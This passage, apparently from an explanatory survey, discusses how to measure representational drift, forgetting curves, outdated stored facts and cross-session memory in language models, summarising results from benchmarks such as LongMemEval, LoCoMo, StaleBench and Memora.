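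Wu also presented the math and programming problems without the chat formatting that surrounded every training example. Processing that formatting uses some of the rows that training on each language changes, so the drift could be larger when people use the model as a chatbot.

### Drift on the inputs that matter

General drift did not show which copy would forget the most about the languages. For that, Wu measured drift on 64 test words from each language, starting from the checkpoint at which the model had just learned it. These are the averages for the first six languages, since no training followed the seventh:

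| | N-gram memory | Shared LoRA | Merged LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drift on learned languages | 39% | 38% | 30% |
| Rise in loss on learned languages, nats | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The N-gram copy had the least general drift but forgot as much as shared LoRA. This is because the model processes a text exactly as before if it looks up no changed rows in the table. Math problems seldom used the rows that language training had changed, but each language shared between 1,277 and 4,911 rows with earlier ones. By the ninth layer, drift in the N-gram copy was 31% on the learned languages and 4% on math.

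Across the 18 combinations of language and method, the rank correlation between drift and the rise in loss was 0.85. Wu repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B and found a correlation of 0.71. That model has no built-in memory table, so Wu added an empty one.

Part of this correlation could reflect the order of the languages, because the first ones went through the most further training, which could increase both drift and forgetting. Comparing the methods within one language removes that explanation. In Wu's results, the method with the larger drift also had the larger rise in loss in 14 of 18 such comparisons on Qwen and 13 of 18 on Llama. There were exceptions, such as Armenian, where N-gram memory had the most drift and the smallest rise in loss.

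Wu trained each Qwen copy only once, with one random seed and one order of languages. The difference between 39% and 38% is therefore too small to be meaningful, and another run could change the larger differences as well.

### When inputs go to the wrong expert

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain 512 subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks ten of them for each token. Such a model can get worse at an old task because the router starts sending the task's inputs to different experts. A tester can measure this routing drift by running the old inputs through the model again and computing the KL divergence between the router's old and new probabilities.

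Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SAME*, separated routing drift from changes in the experts. They trained an image-and-text model on eight tasks in a row, with sets of LoRA weights as the experts. After each later task, they reran the first task's test questions through the router, and its choices moved further and further from the original ones. They then froze the experts as they stood after each task and retrained only the router on the first task's data. Accuracy on the first task still fell short of its original level and tended to get worse as the model learned more tasks, with the sharpest drops after the second and fifth. The retraining gave the router a good chance to find the right experts, so the remaining drop in accuracy is strong evidence that the experts had changed too.

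An experiment on a similar model suggests that better routing can prevent some forgetting. In *PASs-MoE*, Hou, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed the separate router and weighted each expert by how strongly its weights responded to the input. Over seven tasks, this improved backward transfer from −6.64 to −4.24 points and raised final average accuracy from 43.4% to 46.3%. Discouraging changes to the parts of each expert that had mattered for earlier tasks improved backward transfer further, to −2.15. These results are consistent with Xie and colleagues' finding that both the routing and the experts contribute to forgetting.

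Routing can also change when the router's weights do not, because the router takes as input hidden states that may have drifted in earlier layers. Wu's N-gram copy had the same router and experts as the original model, but in the last layer, drift on the math problems was 22% in the experts' input and 75% in their combined output. A switch to different experts could cause such an increase, although Wu did not measure which experts the router chose.

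### Drift as an early warning

A company that regularly updates a model would benefit from a drift score that rises before users notice a problem. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, proposes a measure called Shesha for this purpose. Its basic version measures the stability of one model's representations. It randomly splits the dimensions of the hidden state into two halves and, for each half, computes the cosine distances between all pairs of inputs. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, averaged over 30 random splits. A high score means that both halves arrange the inputs similarly.

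For drift between two models, Raju makes one list from each model's full hidden states and subtracts the rank correlation between the two lists from 1. This drift score doesn't respond to rotations, because rotating all the hidden states leaves the angles between them unchanged. It would be zero in the grocery example even though the answer changes. Raju argues that Shesha is more sensitive than CKA because it responds to rotations, but this applies to the version with two halves and not to the drift score.

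In one of Raju's experiments, nearly all of the 23 pairs of models consist of a base model and a version with further training. But one pairs Pythia-1B with Pythia-1B-deduped, which its makers trained separately on a copy of the data without duplicates. This pair's drift score was 10.6%, lower than the scores of 21 of the other 22 pairs, even though an output head from one model would probably not work on the other's hidden states.

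The average drift over all 23 pairs was 25.1% by Shesha and 12.9% by CKA. Raju interprets this as Shesha being almost twice as sensitive, but the two scores use different scales, so the ratio between them means little. The same problem affects a test in which Raju added increasing noise to the representations of 26 models. Shesha passed a 5% threshold before CKA in 19 models and at the same noise level in the other seven, but a lower threshold for CKA could have reversed this result.

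The three measures perform almost equally well when compared without a threshold. In the noise test, the rank correlation with lost accuracy was 0.927 for Shesha, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of hidden states to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. These correlations may not carry over to real updates, because training moves hidden states in particular directions, while random noise moves them in every direction.

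Each measure needs its own threshold, set using updates known to be harmless. When noise reduced average accuracy by only 0.4 points, the scores were 5.4% for Shesha, 3.9% for CKA and 15.4% for Procrustes. With one threshold for all three, Procrustes will raise the most false alarms. In another of Raju's tests, it raised false alarms in roughly 40% of the cases where accuracy had barely changed, compared with about 7% for Shesha.

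Raju also tested whether stability predicts how easily a model can be steered by pushing its hidden states in a chosen direction. On movie reviews, the label-free stability measure had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the effect of steering so, as in Wu's experiment, a general measure predicted a specific ability poorly. A version that used the reviews' labels to check whether positive and negative reviews were separated had a correlation of 0.96.

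### Layers that change and layers that matter

Even when drift is measured on the right inputs, the part of a model that drifts most may not be the part that matters. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns, which describe how strongly each token draws on the others, changed.

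The researchers used edge attribution patching to find the parts of the network that a task depends on. This method estimates how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if one connection carried the signal from a damaged input, such as a movie review with the word "tedious" masked. They kept the 400 connections with the highest estimates and checked them by swapping in the damaged signals. Performance dropped by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections.

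The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, and these were generally not the layers whose attention had changed most. The mismatch may be partly because attention patterns do not capture changes in the feed-forward parts of a layer, which supplied many of the important components. CKA does reflect these changes, and it showed the largest ones in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

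The important components were more useful for predicting damage to other tasks. The more of them two dissimilar tasks shared, the more fine-tuning on one tended to harm the other. In nine tests on two of the models, the researchers froze the shared components during fine-tuning, and performance on the other task was always better than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 2% to 84%. They did not compare this with freezing an equal number of other components, so some of the benefit may come from training less of the network.

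Large drift can also be a sign of learning. Griffiths and Musolesi fine-tuned small models to answer questions about who did what to whom in a sentence. CKA with the starting model fell to lows of 0.25 to 0.49 in the deeper layers, but the models clearly outperformed versions with frozen layers.

### When drift is a warning

Whether drift does harm depends on what uses the hidden states. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained further with reinforcement learning on math, using 200 math problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. In the original model, a single direction in the hidden states separated the two groups almost perfectly. After reinforcement learning, the direction that separated them had turned by about 63 degrees on average, and the cosine distance between old and new hidden states reached 0.51 at the final layer. A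 newly trained probe still separated the groups perfectly.

The hidden states still contained the information, but along a different direction. Later layers that train along with the hidden states can adapt to this change, but a monitoring program that stores the old direction cannot. Neither can DiRL, a training method that, as Nabi notes, keeps such a direction fixed during reinforcement learning. The experiment provides little evidence about whether reasoning itself survived, because the vocabulary of the questions alone was enough to separate the groups with 96% accuracy.

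Drift in hidden states is harmless when every component that reads them adapts, or when the changes are in directions that do not affect those components. It deserves attention when a component has stayed the same but the hidden states have moved on inputs that require the ability in question. The best evidence of a problem is a shrinking margin on those inputs.

In January, a tester could save the hidden states and margins for a few dozen phrasings of the grocery budget question. Suppose that by June the margin of $400 over $350 has shrunk from 3 to 0.5. Accuracy is unchanged because the assistant still answers $400, but a little more movement in the same direction would make it answer $350. General drift on math problems could stay at 26% throughout.

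## How fast do stored facts fade or go out of date?

Further training can weaken a fact stored in a model's weights, and a fact that stays intact can still go out of date. These need different tests because forgetting depends on training steps, while staleness depends on how much time has passed.

### Three curves that start alike

A forgetting curve shows how much of some material a system retains as further training or time goes by. Researchers usually fit one of three forms, where R is the share retained after t rounds of further training:

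- **Exponential:** R = e^(−λt). Each round removes the same share of what is left.
- **Power law:** R = (1 + t/c)^(−b). The share lost per round shrinks over time, which leaves a long tail.
- **Logarithmic:** R = 1 − a ln(1 + t/c). Once t is large, each tenfold increase in t removes the same number of percentage points, until nothing is left.

The curves below all retain 90% after one round (λ = 0.105, b = 1.11, a = 1.05 and c = 10):

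| Rounds of further training | Exponential | Power law | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 82% | 81% |
| 3 | 73% | 75% | 72% |
| 10 | 35% | 46% | 27% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 14% | 0% |

After three rounds, the curves differ by at most 3 points. On a 100-question test, the standard error at those scores is about 4 points, so a tester who stopped there could not tell whether the model would eventually keep a seventh of the material or none.

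Exponential, power-law and logarithmic curves all lose fewer points per round as time passes, so a slowdown in forgetting doesn't show which one fits. In *FOREVER* (2026), for example, a small Qwen3 model's loss on old tasks rose by 0.0023 per step during the first 60 steps on new ones, about seven times as fast as later. Plotting the data in different ways is a better check. An exponential gives a straight line when the logarithm of R is plotted against t. A power law eventually gives one when both R and t are plotted as logarithms, and a logarithmic curve when only t is.

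The half-life is the time until retention falls to half its starting value. It is 6.6 rounds for the exponential curve, 8.7 for the power law and 6.1 for the logarithmic curve. Only the exponential curve keeps halving at the same interval. After a second half-life, retention is 25% on the exponential curve, 33% on the power law and 16% on the logarithmic curve.

The area under the curve, divided by the length of the test, gives the average retention. Over the first 10 rounds, this is 62% for the exponential and 67% for the power law. Over 100 rounds it is 9% and 21%, so two areas are comparable only if they cover the same range. Whether a higher area is better also depends on the paper. *ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the area under retention, so higher is better, but *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (Khadangi,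 2026) uses a similar name for an area under forgetting, where lower is better.

### A long half-life with little memory

Gu and colleagues tested knowledge editing, a group of methods that change selected facts in the weights without retraining the whole model. They made up to 500 edits in a row to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After every ten edits they retested all the earlier ones, and they measured a fact's age by the number of edits made since. These are some of the results for isolated facts, such as the age of an invented person:

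| Model and editing method | Accuracy on newest edits | Half-life, in edits | Accuracy on earlier edits | Change when the question is reworded, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, WISE | 2% | 52 | 4% | +1 |
| Llama-3 8B, AlphaEdit | 56% | 39 | 28% | −5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, AlphaEdit | 98% | 236 | 73% | −16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AlphaEdit | 100% | over 500 | 98% | −93 |

On Llama-3, WISE has a longer half-life than AlphaEdit, although it hardly stored anything. Its 2% is one correct answer out of 50. A half-life is relative to the starting level, so it means little without that level. The last row shows almost no forgetting, but only for the original wording. A user who asked for the same person's age in other words would rarely get the right answer.

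Guessing can also distort half-lives. Another test by Gu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about who had interacted with whom in a simulated social network. Llama-3 with WISE answered 30% of the newest questions correctly, while random guessing among four options would get 25%. Accuracy at the half-life would be 15%, which is below the guessing level, so the reported half-life of 271 edits is almost useless as a measure of memory. Subtracting the guessing level from accuracy before calculating the half-life would avoid this problem.

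The curves also mix the effect of a fact's age with the effect of the model's condition. Young facts are tested at every stage of the experiment, but a fact can reach an age of 490 edits only near the end, when the model has had almost 500 edits. Most methods did badly beyond 500 edits, so part of the apparent fading with age may be general damage to the model.

### Planting facts in the training data

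In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how facts fade during ordinary pretraining by inserting facts the model could not have seen before. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about imaginary people, places and events, including a government of Mars. They then added these passages while resuming pretraining of OLMo, a model whose training data and checkpoints are public. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased.

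The researchers tracked the log-probability of the phrase that completed a test sentence. It jumped after each appearance, then sank again. Their retention score compares what remains with the total gain:

R(t) = [ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)],

where ℓ is the log-probability and the peak is its highest value within 50 steps of the last appearance. If the log-probability rose from −10 to −8 and later fell to −9, R would be 50%.

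Plotted against the logarithm of t, the score fell in roughly a straight line:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log₁₀(t₂/t₁).

The 7-billion-parameter model lost 14 to 26 percent of the original gain with each tenfold increase in training steps. Facts repeated word for word generally faded faster than paraphrased ones. A late checkpoint appeared to forget repeated text more slowly than earlier ones, but this advantage disappeared when all the checkpoints trained at the same learning rate.

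Chang and colleagues call this relation a power law, but they fitted a logarithmic line, which reaches zero, while a power law never does. Suppose R is 60% after 100 steps and 40% after 1,000. The logarithmic line through those points reaches zero at 100,000 steps, where a power law would still be at 18%. Their main conclusion depends on this difference. They propose a "learnability threshold", meaning that the model never learns a fact, however long training lasts, if the gap between the fact's appearances is longer than the time it takes to fade completely. Under a power law there would be no such threshold. They estimate that complete fading takes between about 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens, but they followed the facts for only about 6 billion tokens after the last appearance, so even the lowest estimate is more than ten times as long as the period they measured.

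The experiment also lacked a control for general changes in the model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) included one in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining. They compared the resulting model with the official version, which had trained on the same data in the same order except for the passages that the inserted documents replaced.

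Training on the inserted papers made the model better at predicting scientific papers in general. Even papers that neither model had trained on became more predictable, by 0.042 nats per token. An inserted paper gained only 0.023 nats more than its partner. Without the partners for comparison, most of the general improvement would have looked like memory of particular documents.

Documents inserted during the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. The true loss was probably larger, because the researchers saved checkpoints an average of 495 updates after a document appeared, when some of its effect had already faded. Early and late documents still had similar effects on the final model. The early ones came at a higher learning rate, so they had a larger effect at first and then lost more of it. A tester with only the final checkpoint would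 therefore have found little sign of forgetting. The later instruction tuning and reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting, leaving 89% of the average effect in place.

### Repetition does not make a fact safe

If facts fade between appearances in the training data, models should best retain the facts that appear most often. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) tested this with real facts in *LMEnt*. They labelled mentions of people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and trained models on the labelled text. Every 20,000 steps, they checked which questions a 1-billion-parameter model had started or stopped answering correctly.

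The model was most likely to both learn and forget the facts that appeared most often. It forgot 5.2% of facts whose subject and answer had appeared together in more than 1,000 passages, and it learned 8% of those that had appeared in only one to ten. It may have forgotten more of the frequent facts partly because it had learned more of them. Some of the losses may also be answers that were close to a tie and flipped back and forth. Still, the result contradicts the idea that enough repetition makes a fact permanent.

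Whether repetition helps depends on what the model learned before. Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Retentive or Forgetful?*, taught the older language model BERT 23 kinds of facts, one after another, in repeated cycles. A version without pretraining forgot each kind almost completely when taught the next, and further cycles hardly helped. A pretrained version retained more with every cycle, although early on it sometimes lost knowledge and then regained it while learning an unrelated kind of fact. Palit and colleagues later found a similar collapse and recovery. A half-life based on the first drop below 50% would count such facts as lost.

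### Conversations stored in the weights

*Evaluating the Long-Term Memory of Large Language Models* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models remember conversations with users. Its dataset, LOCCO, contains 3,080 conversations between a chatbot and 100 imaginary users, all written by a language model. The researchers fine-tuned each model on one period of conversations at a time, then asked about the first period without showing the model any of the text, so it had to rely on what was stored in its weights. The fading depends only on the training in between, not on the dates in the conversations.

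Models of similar size differed greatly. Openchat-3.5 answered 45.5% of the questions correctly after the first period, but had lost 85% of that accuracy by the second. ChatGLM3-6B started lower, at 31%, and kept almost half of its initial accuracy through the sixth. Memories also faded faster when more were stored at once. Qwen1.5-7B kept 36% of its initial accuracy to the end with 20 users, but only 12% with 100.

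When Jia and colleagues divided the conversations into 20 periods, the models' recall of the first period fell almost to zero. Kushal Tirumala and colleagues had reported in 2022 that recall eventually stops falling, and that it stops at a higher level in larger models. Jia and colleagues argue that models in the earlier test had to fill in missing words, which they could often guess from the rest of the sentence. In Jia and colleagues' own test, the models stopped giving the answers, but their weights may still have held some trace of them.

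The researchers also tested rehearsal, but on only one model. Three extra rounds of training on the first period preserved more when spread over the next nine periods than when done straight away. This looks like the benefit of spaced practice in people, but the last spaced round also came about nine periods after the immediate ones, so it was more recent when the later tests took place. Timing cannot explain why more frequent rehearsal improved recall during the first ten periods but weakened it during the next ten, after rehearsal stopped.

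Over long sequences, combining several protections against forgetting works better than using one. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught models 100 sets of questions and answers in a row. Average accuracy afterward was 1.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, 8.1% with the best single protection, and 34.9% with the best combination. That combination had the model practice on examples it generated from earlier sets, kept its predictions close to those of its previous version, protected important weights, and used merged LoRA. The methods ranked similarly after 10 sets and after 100, so early results can help choose a method even when they cannot predict how much it will retain.

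### When the model stays the same

A model that isn't retrained doesn't forget the facts it has stored, but they can go out of date. To track this, testers need material with known dates. For example, they can measure the model's loss on text written after its training data ends.

In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues trained language models on older text and tested them on text from later years. Because later text might simply be harder to predict, they also trained control models on data that included the test period. The models without recent data did worse than the controls, and the gap widened as the test text got newer. Making the models larger did not close the gap, but updating them with new text reduced it.

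Loss on new text reflects missing facts as well as outdated ones. It rises when a company changes its chief executive, but also when a new disease gets a name or a new topic fills the news.

The decline may not be steady either. Some of the forecasting models that Vela and colleagues tested stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly, so accuracy over the first year did not guarantee accuracy in the second.

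Training a model on recent text can make it forget older material. The benchmark TiC-LM (2025) measures both updating and forgetting by training models on 114 successive snapshots of the web and testing them on material from different dates. A model that kept training on new snapshots, with a fixed share of old text mixed in, reached about the same loss as one retrained from scratch, using 2.6 times less computation. The old text was essential for general web pages but less useful in some specialized areas. Including it can help a model retain facts that are still true, but also exposes the model again to outdated ones.

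### Never learned or expired?

A wrong answer about the present does not show whether the model once had the right one. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* addresses this with histories from Wikidata, a public database, that list who held a position, such as head of government or team coach, and when. The dataset has 3,511 questions about 1,342 such facts.

Suppose A coached a team until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C after that. A tester asks two models who coaches the team in 2026:

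| Answer | Model with data up to 2022 | Model with data up to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| C | Correct, although the fact changed after the cutoff | Correct |
| B | Correct at the cutoff, expired since | Already out of date at the cutoff |
| A | Already out of date at the cutoff | Already out of date at the cutoff |
| Someone who never coached the team | Possibly invented | Possibly invented |

Only one of these errors, B from the first model, fits the definition of staleness exactly. When that model answers A, B had already replaced A before its training data ended, so the model either never learned about B or favored the older name. The study calls this answer "stale recall", which can suggest that time since the cutoff caused the error. A name that matches nobody in the database may also belong to a real coach the database is missing.

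In most cases, a second question about an earlier year can distinguish an outdated answer from other errors. If the first model correctly names B as the coach in 2022, it had learned that fact, and its answer of B for 2026 is out of date. If it also gets 2022 wrong, there is no evidence that it ever learned the fact.

This method requires a reliable cutoff, and the published date may not be enough. *Dated Data* (2024), by Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues, found that a model's effective cutoff can differ from the stated one and vary between sources, partly because new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. Some developers give no date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) lists September 2024 for GPT-5 and October 2023 for GPT-4o, but found no public date for DeepSeek-V3.2. The study scores what a model claims to know separately from what it answers correctly, because those claims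 can be wrong. It compares accuracy on facts the model claims to know with accuracy on those it denies knowing, and allows for the 27% that guessing would get right.

### Facts have half-lives too

A model's confidence is almost no help in spotting outdated facts. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* tested this on six models with up to 9 billion parameters. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so chance is 0.5. Measures based on uncertainty, correctness or consistency averaged 0.49 to 0.56. This makes sense because a model can be very sure of a name that was correct throughout its training data.

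The history of the fact was more informative. If a position changed hands ρ times a year before the cutoff, and changes keep coming at that rate, the probability of at least one change within t years is

1 − e^(−ρt).

A coaching job that changed hands four times in eight years has a rate of 0.5 changes per year, so the coach's name has a half-life of 1.4 years. The stored name has a 78% chance of being out of date three years after the cutoff. For a position that changes once in 20 years, the chance is 14%. This formula, which uses nothing from inside the model, reached an AUROC of 0.71 on facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff. It ignores fixed terms of office, which make a change much more likely in some years than in others.

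A linear probe on the hidden states scored higher, at 0.91 on the same questions. The probe probably picks up signs that a fact was likely to change, since the model has no data from after its cutoff and so no record of the change itself. The researchers argue that the signal is specific to each model, because when a position changed hands between two models' cutoffs, the older model nearly always got the higher score for the same question. But each model had its own probe, trained with labels based on that model's cutoff, so some of the difference may come from the probes.

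### What search changes

An assistant with a search tool can answer correctly about events after its training cutoff, so the date of its sources matters more than the date of its training. But the software or the model still has to determine when to search, and low model confidence is a poor indicator that a search is needed.

The same study simulated this decision by letting the system look up 20% of its answers. Choosing them with the linear probe caught 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% for the formula based on past changes and 45% for the model's uncertainty about its first token. The simulation assumed that every search returned the right answer. If one search in ten had returned an outdated page, the probe method would have corrected about 57% of the outdated answers.

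Search can also introduce errors, because an outdated document can override a correct answer from the model. *Stale-Document Poisoning* is named after this problem. A test of an assistant with search therefore needs to include both questions whose answers have changed and questions whose answers have not, and to record the date of each document the assistant used. Otherwise, a tester cannot tell whether an outdated answer came from the weights, a page or, if the assistant has a memory, an old note about the user.

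## How well do assistants keep facts from one session to the next?

Jia and colleagues stored conversations in a model's weights, but most assistants use external memory to store what users tell them. The software has to identify a fact in one session, save it, replace it if it changes, and find it weeks later. Researchers simulate the conversations so that they can test these steps without waiting for weeks.

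### How a multi-session test works

To build *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) start with a question and its answer. They break the answer into statements that the user will make, and a language model playing the user works each one into a conversation with an assistant. The user mentions the fact indirectly, for example by bringing up a new car purchase while asking for help with car insurance. People then check and edit the conversations.

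The researchers scatter these sessions among unrelated distractor sessions and give every session a date. For some questions, a later session changes the fact, so the history contains both an old answer and a new one. The system works through the sessions in order and gets the question only after the last one. Another language model grades the answer, and its grades agreed with those of human experts more than 97% of the time.

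LongMemEval has 500 questions that test whether a system can recall a detail, combine information from several sessions, follow changes, reason about dates, and admit that it doesn't know. Thirty of them test that last ability and are based on something the user never said. The shorter standard history has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens, and the longer one has 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens.

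The choice of distractors affects how hard the test is. If only one session mentions groceries, a simple search will find it. *UTILMEM* (2026) therefore uses whole sessions as distractors, which resemble the evidence in wording and meaning but don't help with the user's request. For a question about the household's grocery budget, a distractor might discuss the food budget for a party.

Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) had published a similar test, LoCoMo, a few months earlier in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. Each conversation is between two simulated people, each with a personality and a timeline of life events. The conversations average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, spread over up to 32 sessions.

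### What one recall score leaves out

According to *Beyond Recall* (2026), the best system in the original LoCoMo study scored 41.4% and people scored 87.9%. The developers of Mem0, a widely used memory system, later reported 91.6%. That score doesn't show that Mem0 remembers conversations better than people do, because researchers do not all use the same questions. For example, *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) leaves out LoCoMo's unanswerable questions, on the grounds that most of the methods it compares cannot handle them, so a system loses no points for inventing answers to them. Of the 1,540 questions that *AMA* (2026) uses, 841 need only one piece of information from the conversation.

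*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) found that 94% of the questions in the LoCoMo test and 85% of those in LongMemEval need evidence from no more than two sessions. Facts never change in LoCoMo, and in LongMemEval they change in at most two sessions. Both tests therefore give little evidence of how well an assistant would keep track of a budget that its user has revised five times.

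They also use each question only once, at the end, so there is no earlier answer to show whether the system lost a fact or never saved it.

### Loss within a single conversation

Some of the loss would occur even without separate sessions, because models also do worse as a single conversation gets longer. Wu and colleagues measured this by giving GPT-4o the LongMemEval questions. It answered 87.0% correctly with only the relevant sessions in its context window, and 60.6% with the whole 115,000-token history.

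In a smaller test with 97 questions and histories of three to six sessions, GPT-4o scored 91.8% with the whole history in its context window. ChatGPT, running the same model but relying on its saved memories, scored 57.7%. The 34-point difference is the loss between sessions. Wu and colleagues observed that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on. These results describe the products as they were in August 2024.

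External memory can also do better than putting the whole history in the context window. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026), a system that searched for passages by meaning scored 78.0% on the same 115,000-token histories, compared with 22.2% when everything was put in the window. The systems ran in their original configurations, so search may not account for the whole difference.

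More recent studies find that the decline within a conversation depends on the task and the model. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues, in which performance dropped by an average of 39% when users revealed a task bit by bit instead of all at once. Some of this drop is not forgetting, since a detail the model made up early on could cause errors later. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) recovered part of the drop by removing the model's earlier replies from the context window.

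In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, but this may be because follow-up questions are harder. *PASK* (2026) followed conversations for up to 60 turns. GPT-5-Mini's score fell from 86.7 to 70.3, while Gemini-3-Flash's rose from 85.6 to 89.2 over the first dozen turns.

A model can also remember an instruction and stop following it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, had users state a lasting rule, such as "all responses in exactly three bullet points", and then continue with related requests. At five points, they made two copies of the conversation and had the model answer the next request in one and restate the rule in the other. Average success across seven models barely changed, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12, but Gemini-3.1-Pro produced 47 of the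 79 failures. In 70 of the 79, the model could still state the rule it had broken, so a test of recall alone would have counted them as successes.

### Why keeping everything is not the ideal

A system that deletes nothing can't lose a fact from storage, but it collects outdated versions. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, tested this with 468 real facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. The memory received each version in order, and the question asked for the current one. Here are three ways of managing the memory:

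| Method | Current version ranked first | Outdated version ranked first | Current version in top five | Both versions in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, rank by similarity to the question | 46.4% | 53.0% | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| Keep everything, then put the newer of the two best matches first | 92.5% | 4.9% | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| Overwrite the old version when a new one arrives | 97.2% | 0.4% | 98.5% | 0% |

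All three methods would get the same retention score if the test checked only whether the current fact is among the top five results. But the first method ranks an outdated version at the top more than half the time. The question "Which team does Peter Sagan play for now?" matches the old team and the new one about equally well, so similarity alone is not enough to rank the current answer first.

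Ranking the current fact first does not guarantee a correct answer if outdated versions also appear in the results. Murshed compared two memories that ranked the same statement first for every question. One had overwritten the outdated versions, and the other had kept them further down the list. When two language models answered from these results without seeing any dates, overwriting raised their accuracy by 29.5 and 65.6 points. Contamination, Murshed's term for the share of questions with both current and outdated versions in the top results, predicted which memory would lead to better answers more reliably than the first result did.

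Deleting has risks too, because the software must recognize that two statements are about the same fact. The overwriting method in the table looks for the subject's full name. When every later statement used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the method's share of correct first results fell from 97.2% to 16.9%. Another method overwrote the stored statement most similar to the new one, if the two were similar enough. Even with full names, it left the current version out of the top five results for 7% of questions, compared with 1.5% for the methods in the table.

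A memory system can also reduce contamination to zero by deleting everything, so Murshed always reports contamination together with the share of current facts found. *MemConflict* (2026) similarly defines a useful memory as one that is still valid, correct and applicable to the question.

### A score that penalizes outdated facts

Uddin and colleagues built Memora to test memory for facts that change often. A program simulates ten users and records everything each one adds, changes or withdraws. Language models turn the record into conversations, and three other models check that each conversation contains the intended change and no extra facts. Updates and deletions make up about a third of the changes to memory in the one-week histories and slightly more in the longer ones.

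The test has three kinds of question. Remembering questions require stored information, such as a to-do list, recommending questions require suggestions that fit the user's current tastes, and reasoning questions require a calculation or a judgment. In one example from Uddin and colleagues, a user with a weekly grocery budget of $100 reports spending $45.50 in one session and $30.25 in another, then asks whether they are within budget. The assistant should answer that $24.25 remains.

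Each question comes with a list of valid facts that the answer should include and outdated facts that it should leave out. The score, Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy, is

FAMA = max[0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA)], with λ = N(outdated) / [N(valid) + N(outdated)].

MPA is the share of valid facts that the answer includes, FAA is the share of outdated facts that it avoids, and each N is the number of facts on the corresponding list. The penalty therefore equals the number of outdated facts in the answer divided by the total number of facts on both lists.

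Suppose a user asks for a summary of the household budget. Four entries are valid, including $550 for groceries. Two others, the old grocery figure of $400 and a canceled gym membership, are outdated. λ is therefore 2/6, or 0.33.

| Answer | MPA | FAA | Penalty | FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four valid entries | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Four valid and two outdated entries | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
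| Three valid entries | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Three valid entries and one outdated entry | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Two outdated entries | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

An answer that repeats everything the user ever said would get a perfect score on ordinary recall, but it scores lower on FAMA than an answer that misses one valid entry and contains nothing outdated.

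The formula has weaknesses. It gives zero both to an answer with only outdated figures and to "I don't know", although the first could lead the user to overspend. The penalty for using an outdated fact also depends on how many facts the lists contain. One outdated fact lowers the score by 0.5 if the lists contain one valid and one outdated fact, but by only 0.1 if they contain nine valid and one outdated.

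The table shows average FAMA, on a scale of 0 to 100, for histories of a week, a month and a quarter:

| System | Remembering | Recommending | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 71.8, 41.9, 40.8 | 35.0, 37.5, 35.0 | 2.0, 2.0, 5.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2, 42.0, 39.1 | 48.9, 44.1, 33.9 | 30.0, 14.0, 11.0 |
| MemoBase | 43.6, 20.1, 15.2 | 68.9, 58.5, 45.6 | 18.0, 7.0, 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 without external memory | 25.3, 19.9, 23.4 | 54.8, 51.1, 53.4 | 4.7, 0, 1.0 |

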